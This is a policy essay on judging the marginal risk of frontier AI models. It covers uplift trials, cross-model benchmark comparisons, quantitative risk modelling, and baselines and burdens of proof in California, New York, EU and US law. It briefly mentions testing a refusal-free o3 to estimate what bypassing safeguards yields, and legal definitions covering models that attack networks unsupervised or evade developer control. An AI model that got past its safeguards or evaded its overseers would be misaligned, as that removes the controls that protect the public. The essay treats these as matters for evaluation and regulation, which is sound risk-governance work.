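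*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes requiring a p-value below 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. This is a sensible guard against false discoveries, but when a study tests whether a model is dangerous, the stricter threshold also makes real dangers easier to miss.

Ruling out a small effect takes a lot of people. If a proportion p succeeds in both groups, and the aim is an 80% chance of showing that AI multiplies success by less than M, each group needs roughly

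n ≈ 2 × (1 − p)/p × (2.8 / ln M)²

If 6.6% of the control group succeed (p), as in the study by Hong and colleagues, ruling out a doubling of that rate takes about 460 people per group, six times as many as they had. Measuring a new model against those already available would require giving the control group access to the existing models, and the difference to detect would probably be smaller. Ruling out an increase of a quarter (M = 1.25) would take about 4,500 people per group. With an easier task at which 55% of the control group succeed, about 260 per group would be enough to rule out the same increase, but easy tasks are not usually the ones that stop attackers.

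If participants in a trial use the model clumsily, or the control group secretly uses AI, the two groups' results will look more alike. Researchers usually have a reason to prevent this because it makes an effect harder to show, but in a non-inferiority trial it makes it easier to conclude that the model adds little risk. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model, although doing so might have helped them find mistakes. (Participants who uploaded more images did not do better at growing cells, so this may not have mattered.) A developer relying on such a trial should have to show that people used the model competently, for instance by including a task at which AI is known to help.

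The margin has to come from a judgement about harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. Based on that forecast, a regulator who wanted to rule out a doubling of this likelihood could set the margin at 5, and the mid-2025 models would pass. A regulator unwilling to accept a 20% rise would need a much smaller margin. The forecast is an informed guess, but without some estimate of this kind, no one can say what size of uplift matters.

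### Giving the same task to several models

The second method is much faster and needs no volunteers. Testers run the new model and existing ones on the same tasks under the same conditions, then compare the scores. If an existing model does as well, the new one adds little capability. Anthropic used this method in June 2026 to argue against the restrictions on Fable 5.

OpenAI measured added risk before releasing its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared a version of the larger gpt-oss model, adapted to approximate the worst case, with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They also compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below its "High" threshold for biological and cyber risk.

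On OpenAI's four biology tests, the adapted gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. It was generally more capable than the three other open-weight models, but mostly only slightly. It scored about the same as Kimi K2 on practical knowledge that experts rarely write down, slightly better than DeepSeek's model on finding errors in laboratory protocols, and within the margin of error of all three on long written answers. It was significantly better than all three at working out why an experiment had failed. In separate tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

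Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that at least one existing open model came close to matching the adapted gpt-oss on most evaluations. A sceptical regulator could reply that the exception is the test closest to the help a novice would need when something goes wrong in a laboratory.

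OpenAI adapted gpt-oss to simulate the worst case but tested rival open models without adapting them. The rivals would probably have scored higher if they had been adapted too, so the true gap between them and gpt-oss is probably smaller than the measured one. This strengthens the claim that gpt-oss added little risk. It also means that the models already available were probably more dangerous, and absolute risk therefore higher, than the scores suggest.

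The use of o3 as a baseline is more debatable. OpenAI tested a version that would not refuse requests, as an upper estimate of what someone could get by bypassing o3's safeguards. People who expect those safeguards to fail will accept the comparison, but those who trust them will say that the public did not have o3's full capabilities and that only the open-weight models belong in the baseline.

The baseline models had already changed before OpenAI finished. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out too late for SecureBio to test. Since then, gpt-oss has joined the baseline, and later releases have raised it further. By June 2026, Anthropic's comparison included Kimi K2.7, a successor to Kimi K2. Tse and colleagues describe open-weight models as increasingly at the frontier in their capabilities. Because nobody can recall these models, the open-weight baseline is the best score any of them has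 ever reached, and it cannot fall. If successive releases score 40, 45, 44 and 60, the baseline rises from 40 to 45, stays there, then rises to 60. A model that scores 58 would have added 13 points before the last release but adds nothing after it. OpenAI's 2025 result therefore can't show how much a new model would add now, or how much harm people could do with the open models released since.

A comparison can also hide a difference between models. If the task is easy enough for every model to pass, the result doesn't show how they would compare on harder tasks. Two models may also both be counted as able to do a task when one succeeds nine times in ten and the other once in fifty. That gap may matter little for finding software flaws, because an attacker can run the weaker model hundreds of times and check the results automatically. It matters a great deal in laboratory work, where each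 attempt may take weeks. A fair comparison has to report success rates and cost as well as whether a model ever succeeded.

These scores also leave out the person using the model. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often did better than novices working with them, so novices were not getting the most out of the models. Two models with the same score could differ in how well they explain things to a beginner, or in how much they speed up an expert. Most benchmark tasks are also short, whereas an attack can take months. Until recently, developers could use benchmarks to argue that a model was safe because it did worse than experts. METR notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Developers can no longer make that argument for models that score this well, but the laboratory trial suggests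 that high scores aren't enough to show that a model is dangerous.

### Modelling each step of an attack

The third method starts from the harm and works back to the model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a December 2025 paper from the non-profit SaferAI, breaks a scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at every step, and the damage from a successful attack. Analysts set these values for a world without AI, and experts then adjust them for a model with given benchmark results. In simplified form, for one scenario:

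expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts each × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ) × damage per success

where each p is the chance of completing a step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. A made-up ransomware scenario shows how the estimates combine:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 20 | 24 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 6 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 50% | 60% |
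| Chance of taking control of it | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of locking the data | 50% | 50% |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 million | $1.1 million |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $23.8 million |

The marginal risk is $13.8 million a year. No factor rises by more than a quarter, but the increases multiply to more than double the damage. Disagreements about the factors also multiply. Someone who thinks that AI raises each factor by half as much will expect an increase of about 57%, rather than the table's 138%. But the table lets both sides see which rows they disagree about. They can then argue about, say, how many more criminal groups would attempt ransomware if they had the model, instead of whether the model is "dangerous".

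The SaferAI researchers ask each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. The simulation draws values at random from these ranges many times and calculates the harm each time.

The researchers ran a small check on whether a specialist reviewing the baseline figures would notice errors. They took twelve probabilities for a ransomware scenario, replaced three with false values, and rewrote the reasons to match. The reviewer, a cybersecurity expert, objected to all three. They had raised the chance of running malicious code on the victim's machines from 50% to 85%, and he suggested about 60%. They had raised the chance of gaining administrator rights from 70% to 90%, which he thought "a little high". They had cut the chance of collecting the victim's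 confidential files from 90% to 25%, but he did not expect the stated obstacle to be significant.

The researchers say this shows that the process works as planned, at least for cyber risk. The evidence is encouraging but weak. The check tested one reviewer on three false values, after the researchers had warned him that the scenario might contain some. A reviewer who criticized every figure would also have caught all three, so his reactions to the nine genuine figures matter just as much. More importantly, he was reviewing figures for a world without AI, where experts can draw on past attacks. The check did not test whether anyone can estimate how those figures change with AI, which is usually what a developer and a regulator disagree about.

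That second kind of estimate was much less stable. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the same group and outside collaborators applied the method to nine scenarios. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. Because the work took so long, these experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For the others, the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five experts with different backgrounds. The model also estimated the ransomware scenario, and its simulated experts were close to the human experts on probabilities but far apart from them on quantities such as the number of attackers. The humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were higher, sometimes more than ten times as high.

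AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, the risk apparently fell. The simulated experts reasoned that unreliable AI tools could hinder skilled attackers. But they also tended to give narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the calculated average, so part of the fall came from how the estimates were made. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. For now, a developer who cited such a model to prove that its AI's risk was below a legal limit would be relying on more precision than the method has.

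Risk modelling covers some of what the other methods miss. The scenarios include attackers from amateurs to state agencies, and they follow an attack from the first attempt to the damage. The estimates can also be reused for a new model by entering its benchmark scores, until models solve every task in the benchmark. But the scenarios favour attacks that have happened before, so a new kind of attack may not appear. The method probably understates rare, extreme losses, and it ignores some connections between factors, such as the likelihood that more groups will try an attack once it becomes easier. It also has the weaknesses of the benchmarks it uses. If those consist of short puzzles, experts still have to guess what success at them implies for an operation lasting months.

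Unlike the other two methods, this one makes predictions that real-world data could prove wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly figures don't change, the model needs correcting. One of the SaferAI models predicts that when AI can solve every task in BountyBench, a test based on real software flaws, each ransomware group will carry out enough additional attacks that both lock and steal data for security firms to see the increase in their records. Even then, it would be hard to say which AI model was responsible, because several new ones would probably have come out in the meantime.

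## What comparison do laws and official reviews use?

Some laws set a baseline before any dispute begins. California's current law disregards what other AI models can do. A bill the governor vetoed in 2024 would have counted some other models, and US export rules count only foreign ones.

### California and New York: other AI models don't count

California's law on frontier AI, usually called SB 53, depends on the term "catastrophic risk". *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents that involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight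 to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risk from information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook or website. A foundation model is any AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The term covers practically every chatbot because it has no minimum size, unlike "frontier model", which applies only to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Even a small open-weight model that anyone can download therefore doesn't count as a public source.

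SB 53 uses a pre-AI baseline for the information a model provides. If a chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent, its developer can cite a textbook with much the same explanation, but not a rival chatbot. Two developers with equivalent models therefore can't each report that they added nothing by citing each other's model, and a series of releases can't raise the baseline.

The exclusion is all-or-nothing, whereas the formula for marginal risk subtracts a baseline. If the information is public in a "substantially similar form", none of the risk from it counts; otherwise all of it does. Much depends on that phrase, which the law doesn't define. Suppose a model takes facts scattered across 40 journal articles and assembles them into one procedure. The developer could argue that every fact is already public, and an official could answer that no public source contains the assembled procedure.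 The official's reading fits the word "form" better. It also fits better when a model looks at a photograph of someone's failed experiment and explains what went wrong, since no website explains that person's particular mistake.

The wording also leaves unclear whether a chatbot's instructions count toward the baseline once somebody posts them on a public forum, which is arguably a source other than a foundation model. If they do count, the baseline would rise as AI-written text accumulates online, and a developer could benefit from the spread of its own model's output.

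The exclusion doesn't apply to a model that breaks into a network by itself, because the model is acting rather than supplying information. The developer might still argue that its model does not "materially contribute" to a harm if the attacker could have used another model. This reading seems strained, because a tool contributes to a harm even if the attacker could have used a different one.

Some dangerous uses fall outside the definition regardless of the baseline. The cyberattack provision covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight. Amazon's researchers were directing Fable 5 when they prompted it to write code that exploited a vulnerability. A criminal who did the same and then launched the attack personally would probably not trigger the provision. Much of the dispute over Fable 5 could therefore hardly have arisen under SB 53.

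An analysis for the California Legislature lists the exclusion for public information among the amendments to the original bill. The law's findings cite the California report on frontier AI by Bommasani and colleagues, who had asked what AI adds to the risks of earlier technologies such as search engines. The exclusion makes roughly the same distinction between added and existing risk.

SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. The law does not stop anyone from releasing a model, and it lets developers choose their own thresholds and does not forbid a competitor clause. But a company that reported no catastrophic risk only because a rival's chatbot gives the same weapons advice would be relying on a comparison that the law's definition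 of catastrophic risk does not allow. It might then have to defend its report under the ban on materially false or misleading statements, which exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

New York has copied California's definition. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, contains the same exclusion word for word. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original act used a different term, "critical harm", which started at 100 deaths or serious injuries. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

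Two New York provisions could allow other comparisons. A new office in the Department of Financial Services may add reporting requirements, and it could use them to make developers state their baselines. The act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. After an attack, a developer could therefore point to a rival's model in court, even though that model doesn't count when the developer assesses weapons information in advance.

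### SB 1047: smaller AI models count

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have prohibited the release of a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

SB 1047's exclusion resembles SB 53's but uses a different baseline. Harm from a model's information did not count if an ordinary person could reasonably get that information from sources other than a "covered model" or a derivative of one. To be covered, a newly trained model had to take more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Any AI model below either limit therefore counted as another source, unless it was adapted from a covered one. A developer could have cited a cheap open-weight model in its defence, which it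 can't do under SB 53.

This baseline would also have changed over time. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the computing limit each year. If it had raised the limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, every model between those limits would have stopped being covered and become a source that other developers could cite. Cheaper computing would have had a similar effect. A model that cost $120 million to train would have been covered, but after prices halved, a new model of the same size would have cost $60 million and been part of the baseline.

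The LessWrong forum post *my takes on SB 1047* points out that developers could be liable under SB 1047 for public information that an "ordinary person" couldn't get. An article in a specialist journal might be an example. SB 53 has no "ordinary person" test, so the same article may protect a developer under that law if it presents the information in a similar form.

Under the bill, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could also have considered whether its safety protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers with comparably powerful models. This comparison was relevant but "not conclusive", so matching other developers' inadequate precautions would not by itself have protected a developer from liability.

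### The EU Code: the developer writes the test

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Under the Code, a company whose model has "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models, identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must complete this process before it puts the model on the EU market.

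The company also writes the criteria for what is acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises the requirement as clear and measurable thresholds for each risk, and the institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) adds that decisions to develop or release a model depend on these thresholds. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), companies define these tiers in advance, by what a model can do. Such tiers are absolute, because whether a model reaches one doesn't depend on what other models can do.

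But the Code does not prescribe a baseline. It refers throughout to risks "stemming from the model" and doesn't specify what the situation would be if the model didn't exist. A company could try to write a comparison with existing tools into its tiers, as Amazon and Microsoft have done in their frameworks, but it would have to justify this in a document that the European AI Office receives unredacted.

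Samwald and colleagues use other companies' models as evidence in the analysis. They suggest market analyses of what other available models can do, and they say a serious incident with a similar model may be a reason for a company to review its framework. When the data don't yet allow a complete assessment, they apply a precautionary principle, under which companies should consider how fast people are adopting models and how fast the technology is developing. Growth in the field is therefore a reason to look for more risks.

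A more formal comparison is whether a model is "similarly safe" to another. An independent evaluator normally has to test a model, but according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a company can claim an exemption if its model is similarly safe to one already shown to comply with the Code, judged partly by comparable benchmark results. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes a second exemption, under which "similarly safe or safer" models don't need published summaries of their safety documents.

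This rule is almost the reverse of a competitor clause. The reference model must have passed, so a company can't use a rival's model with weak safeguards. A successful comparison saves the company some testing and publication but doesn't raise the amount of risk it may accept. The rule resembles the GAMAB principle in transport and has the same weakness when new models join the market without replacing older ones.

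### The US order of June 2026: a secret threshold

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), ten days before the government restricted Fable 5. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others.

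Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before an early release to "other trusted partners", whom the developers and the government may choose together. The public release may come later.

All of this is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Lawyers still expect the order to matter. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline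 to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

The threshold appears absolute, because the order mentions no baseline. However, it concerns capability rather than risk, so a designation does not depend on who would attack, how much damage they would do, or whether safeguards would stop them. A designation is also not necessarily a finding that the model should stay off the market. Another section of the order directs officials to help hospitals, banks and utilities get access to covered models, where appropriate, so that they can defend themselves.

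The classified threshold may still be based on a comparison with what attackers already have. Suppose the best public model scores 70 on the classified test. The NSA could set the threshold at 60 because it considers that level dangerous, or at 75 because that is clearly beyond what attackers already have. A new model that scores 65 would be covered in the first case but not in the second. If the threshold stays at 75 while public models reach 90, it will cover models that add nothing to what is available. If the NSA raises it with each major release, a very dangerous model might never be covered. The order directs agencies to "develop and maintain" the process, which allows either a fixed or a rising threshold.

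Outsiders can't find out which approach the NSA took. The agencies finalised the framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, and the government later refused to release records about it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) described it as "built behind closed doors".

The secrecy matters more than the choice of baseline to a developer who wants to contest a result. Anthropic argued its case over Fable 5 by pointing to other models. To contest a classified score the same way, a developer would need to know the tasks, the threshold, rival models' scores, and whether the testers had switched off the safeguards. The order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so officials decide how much to reveal. They would presumably have to withhold rivals' results, since the framework promises confidentiality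 to every participating developer, and only the government would then be able to make the comparison.

The order also has no appeal procedure, unlike the EU's rules on classifying models, and creates no rights enforceable in court. A developer who disagrees can refuse access or release the model anyway. But the order leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact, and a high score could give officials a reason to use them, for example by imposing export controls, as they did on Fable 5.

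### Foreign availability: a marginal test in export law

US export law has a detailed procedure for the argument that a restriction is pointless because people can get the same thing elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, Part 768 of the export regulations, contains four criteria. The Secretary of Commerce can find foreign availability only if a comparable item meets all of them:

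- A country can actually get the item, because it makes the item itself or can obtain it from a third country.
- The source is outside US jurisdiction.
- The quantity is large enough to make the US control ineffective.
- The quality is comparable in function, technological approach, performance, service life and any other feature relevant to the purpose of the control.

Any company can ask at any time for the removal of a control because of foreign availability. A company refused an export licence can ask within 90 days for a review of that decision. Official technical advisory committees can also certify foreign availability to a listed group of countries that includes China and Russia, and the Secretary can start an assessment without a request. The bureau begins an assessment once it has enough evidence to believe the claim may be right. The Secretary then has four months to decide on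 a company's claim.

If the Secretary finds foreign availability, the bureau must normally lift the control. The president can keep it for six months on national security grounds, but the government must then negotiate with the countries that supply the item to end its availability. The president can extend the six months by up to 12 more if the talks are making progress. If the item is still available after that, the bureau must lift the control. A company can appeal a finding that an item isn't available abroad, but not the president's decision.

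This comes closer to a true marginal test than anything in the AI laws, because the criteria concern what the restriction would change. It also addresses two problems that competitor clauses don't. First, the obligation to negotiate assumes a government may be able to reduce foreign supply, so existing risk from others is not simply taken as given. Second, a company can't use a series of small licences to build up exports that would together defeat the control. Applied to AI, this rule would catch a developer who split one large advance into five small releases.

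When the Secretary lifts a control on an item because of foreign availability, another provision also lifts it for similar but less sophisticated items. If this applied to AI models, one strong foreign model could end national security controls on every weaker American model of the same kind.

The rules were still in the federal regulations when the Fable 5 dispute began. The eCFR, the government's online edition, included *§ 768.7 Procedures* in its version current as of 11 June 2026, the day before the restrictions. Their legal basis is less certain because, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 768.6*, they were issued under the old Export Administration Act, most of which Congress replaced in 2018. A developer that invoked the rules would probably face an argument about whether the deadlines still apply.

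An AI model could fall within the rules, which define an "item" as any commodity, software or technology, but there are several obstacles. Part 768 covers only controls imposed for national security, not those based on foreign policy alone. It is also written for items that change hands, whereas users of a closed model send questions to the developer's servers and never receive the model. The bureau's examples of useful evidence include catalogues, sales receipts and eyewitness reports of a machine in operation.

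An open-weight model from abroad would easily meet the first two criteria. Quantity is harder to judge, because copies cost almost nothing but running a large model takes chips. A country short of chips might have the model and still be unable to use it on the scale its armed forces need. Quality would probably be the hardest criterion to settle. Of the two rivals that Anthropic named, GPT-5.5 wouldn't count because OpenAI is American, which leaves the Chinese Kimi K2.7. If Kimi matched only what the researchers had got Fable 5 to do, Anthropic could argue that the two models were comparable for the purpose of the control. The bureau could reply that Kimi should be compared with everything Fable 5 could do if its safeguards failed.

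Even a successful claim could have come too late. Four months is about 120 days, and Fable 5 was offline for 18.

### One model under every test

Suppose an American company with $2 billion in yearly revenue wants to release a closed model, M. Training M took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and cost $300 million. M can write complete instructions for a chemical weapon from facts scattered through specialist journals. It can also break into a company network without human help in 8 out of 10 tests.

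Two other models are already available. R, a closed model from an American rival, is as good as M at both tasks and has passed the EU process. C, a Chinese open-weight model, gives the same weapons instructions but succeeds in only 5 out of 10 break-ins. Its training took 5 × 10²⁵ operations. No book or website sets out the weapons instructions in a similar form.

| Test | Does R help M's developer? | Does C help? | Result for M |
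|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE | No | No | Both abilities count; the developer must assess and report the risk but may release |
| SB 1047 | No | Yes, for the instructions | The break-ins still count; no release if the risk is unreasonable |
| EU Code | Possibly, to avoid outside testing | No | Depends on the developer's own tiers |
| Order of June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on a secret cyber threshold; the weapons instructions don't matter |
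| Foreign availability | No, because it is American | Yes, if the quality is comparable | The control may have to go |

C makes the largest difference. It doesn't count under SB 53 because it is a foundation model. Its training took less than 10²⁶ operations, so under SB 1047 it would have counted as a source of the weapons instructions if an ordinary person could reasonably get them from it. Under the EU Code, it can't serve as a reference model unless somebody shows that it complies. Of the two rivals, only C matters in export law.

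Export officials would then have to decide whether 5 out of 10 is comparable with 8 out of 10. On a single attempt, M is clearly better. But an attacker who can try three times with C will succeed at least once in 87.5% of cases, if the attempts are independent:

1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

That is more than M's 80% on one attempt, though M would reach 99.2% with three. The two models are nearly equivalent if attempts are easy to repeat and defenders don't notice the failures, but not if the first failure alerts the defenders.

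Small changes to the facts would reverse some of these answers but not others. If C's training had taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations and cost $150 million, C would no longer have helped M's developer under SB 1047. If R came from a French company, it would count under export law, and M's developer would have a much stronger claim because R is just as good at break-ins. If a chemist put the full instructions on a public website, those instructions would no longer count towards catastrophic risk in California or New York, even though the world would be more dangerous.

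## Who has to prove what?

In the largest laboratory trial of AI help for novices, the data were compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. A developer required to prove that AI did not double novices' success would have failed, and so would a regulator required to prove that AI raised it at all. A law could therefore have kept those models off the market or left them on it, depending on which side had to prove its case.

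### What "burden of proof" covers

The burden of proof includes a duty to produce evidence, such as test results and internal documents, and a duty to persuade the decision-maker. Whoever has the duty to persuade loses if the decision-maker is still unsure after seeing all the evidence. A law can give these duties to different sides, for example by making a developer hand over all its test results but leaving the regulator to convince a judge that the model is dangerous.

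The standard of proof is how convincing the case must be. Civil courts in Britain and America usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, while criminal courts require far more certainty to convict.

A law also needs a default for the period before a dispute is resolved. The model might stay on sale, stay off the market, or stay on sale with extra safeguards. Fable 5 stayed offline while Anthropic and the US government disagreed about it. If the default is a ban and the decision takes a year, a developer can lose a year's sales even if it is certain to win. The side the default favours also has little reason to hurry. If a model stays on sale until somebody proves it dangerous, its developer gains nothing from a quick test.

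### Thin evidence leaves the default in place

Rare harms leave few records. Suppose 30 comparable models have each been in public use for a year without causing a catastrophe. At the usual 95% confidence, that record rules out a yearly chance above about 9.5% per model, but nothing lower:

1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

Ruling out a chance of 1% would take about 300 such years, and the models would be obsolete long before then.

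Bommasani and colleagues say that AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation, and they would let policymakers use modelling, simulation and historical comparisons as well as observed harms. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on managing AI risks, because the technology changes so quickly. Estimates based on these kinds of evidence have wide ranges. Suppose experts put the probability that a model will cause serious added harm between 0.5% and 8%, and the legal threshold is 2%. The regulator can't show that the probability is above 2%, and the developer can't show that it is below, so whichever side has the burden of proof loses. If the range were 3% to 8%, the regulator would win whichever side had the burden. The burden of proof therefore affects the outcome only when the range includes the threshold, which will often happen with estimates this rough.

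### How likely must the harm be?

Decision theory offers a way to choose the line. Let p be the probability that releasing the model would cause serious added harm, meaning harm that a restriction would have prevented. Let C be the cost of a needless restriction and H the cost of a mistaken release. A restriction turns out to be needless with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. The expected cost of release is p × H. Restricting is the cheaper choice if

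p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C/(C + H)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%, the usual standard in civil courts. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the cut-off for conviction is 10/11, or 91%. With dangerous AI models, failing to act is usually the worse mistake, so the cut-off for acting is well below 50%.

Suppose a regulator and a developer agree that p is 5% and that a needless restriction causes a loss of 1 unit. The regulator thinks a mistaken release would cause a loss of 50 units, and the developer thinks 10.

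| | Regulator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a mistaken release (H) | 50 | 10 |
| Cut-off, C/(C + H) | 2.0% | 9.1% |
| Expected cost of release at 5% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected cost of restriction at 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Decision | Restrict | Release |

A new study could end this disagreement only by moving the shared estimate below 2% or above 9%. The regulator also has to accept that, if the 5% estimate is accurate, 19 out of 20 such restrictions will be needless. The developer can then truthfully say that its model is probably harmless, even though the policy is still worthwhile by the regulator's figures.

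Even honest people may get the wrong cut-off from the rule if they count only the costs that fall on them. Suppose a needless restriction costs society 1 and an attack costs it 50. A developer that bears the whole cost of the restriction but only a tenth of the harm from an attack will use a cut-off of 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%. An official who would take all the blame for an attack but bears only a tenth of the cost of a needless restriction will use 0.1/(0.1 + 50), or about 0.2%.

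The rule can also give a different answer for the default than for the final decision. Suppose a conclusive test will take a month, and C is the cost of a year's restriction. Waiting for the test costs at most a twelfth of C. If the model is open-weight, releasing it now risks the whole of H, because nobody can recall it. With the developer's own figures, the cut-off for waiting is

(1/12)/(1/12 + 10) ≈ 0.8%

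At 5%, even the developer should wait. The developer of a closed model could release it now and withdraw it if the test went badly. If the harm built up evenly over the year, a month's release would risk only a twelfth of H, and the cut-off would stay at 9%.

The formula gives little guidance when the stakes are extreme. If H is a million times C, a one-in-a-million chance of disaster would justify a restriction. No test can measure a chance that small, so whichever side has to persuade will always lose.

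### When the developer must show safety

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms. An AI developer might claim that its model's marginal risk is below an agreed limit because novices gain little from the model, the safeguards withstand determined users, the company would notice misuse in time, and thieves could not copy the model. A regulator can examine each claim and ask for more evidence on the weakest.

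How the claims fit together matters as much as how strong each one is. Suppose each of the four claims is 95% certain and they are independent. If the argument needs all four, the chance that it holds is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If any one of them would be enough to prevent the harm, the chance that all four fail is about one in 160,000. In practice the claims are rarely independent, since a new method of attack might defeat several safeguards at once.

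The best reason to give developers this burden is that they hold the information and other people bear much of the harm. The developer has the model, the unpublished test results and the usage records, and it decides how much testing to do. Counting limited evidence against the developer gives it a reason to pay for better evidence, such as a trial like the $1.9 million laboratory study, which could only hurt its case if limited evidence counted in its favour.

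EU law puts part of the burden on developers. The AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and models with such capabilities count as having systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*). The provider, usually the developer, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will (European Commission, *Article 52*). The same article lets the provider argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, but the Commission must reject arguments that are not "sufficiently substantiated".

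The provider therefore has to produce the evidence and persuade the Commission. The standard is demanding because the Commission expects arguments that clearly undermine the presumption. The extra duties also apply by default. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider whose arguments succeed is released from these duties only when it is told of the decision, while one whose arguments fail has owed them since its model met the threshold.

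The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A provider that makes the usual argument about marginal risk, that its model can do only what the leading models already do, would therefore confirm the classification. It has to show instead that its model is well behind those models. Safeguards don't help either, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage systemic risk rather than a reason to think there is none.

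A provider that loses may still sell the model but must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These burdens are fairly light, so C is low and the formula supports a low cut-off. A presumption that led straight to a ban would need a much stronger justification.

There appear to be no public reports of a provider using the rebuttal. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk but does not mention publishing the arguments it rejects, so an unsuccessful attempt could easily go unnoticed. A company may also be reluctant to argue that its new model is far behind its competitors'. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review, so the number of models above it may change.

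Even after classification, providers keep considerable control over what they have to prove. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that providers partly decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. They don't have to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. This would at least let the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, see whether a company had set itself an easy standard.

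### Can anyone prove a negative?

A common objection to making developers prove safety is that nobody can prove a negative. Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, explains that a provider contesting the EU presumption of systemic risk has to demonstrate, based on the model's capabilities, that the model presents no such risk. Taken literally, that would be impossible, because people can make an unlimited variety of requests and no test can cover them all.

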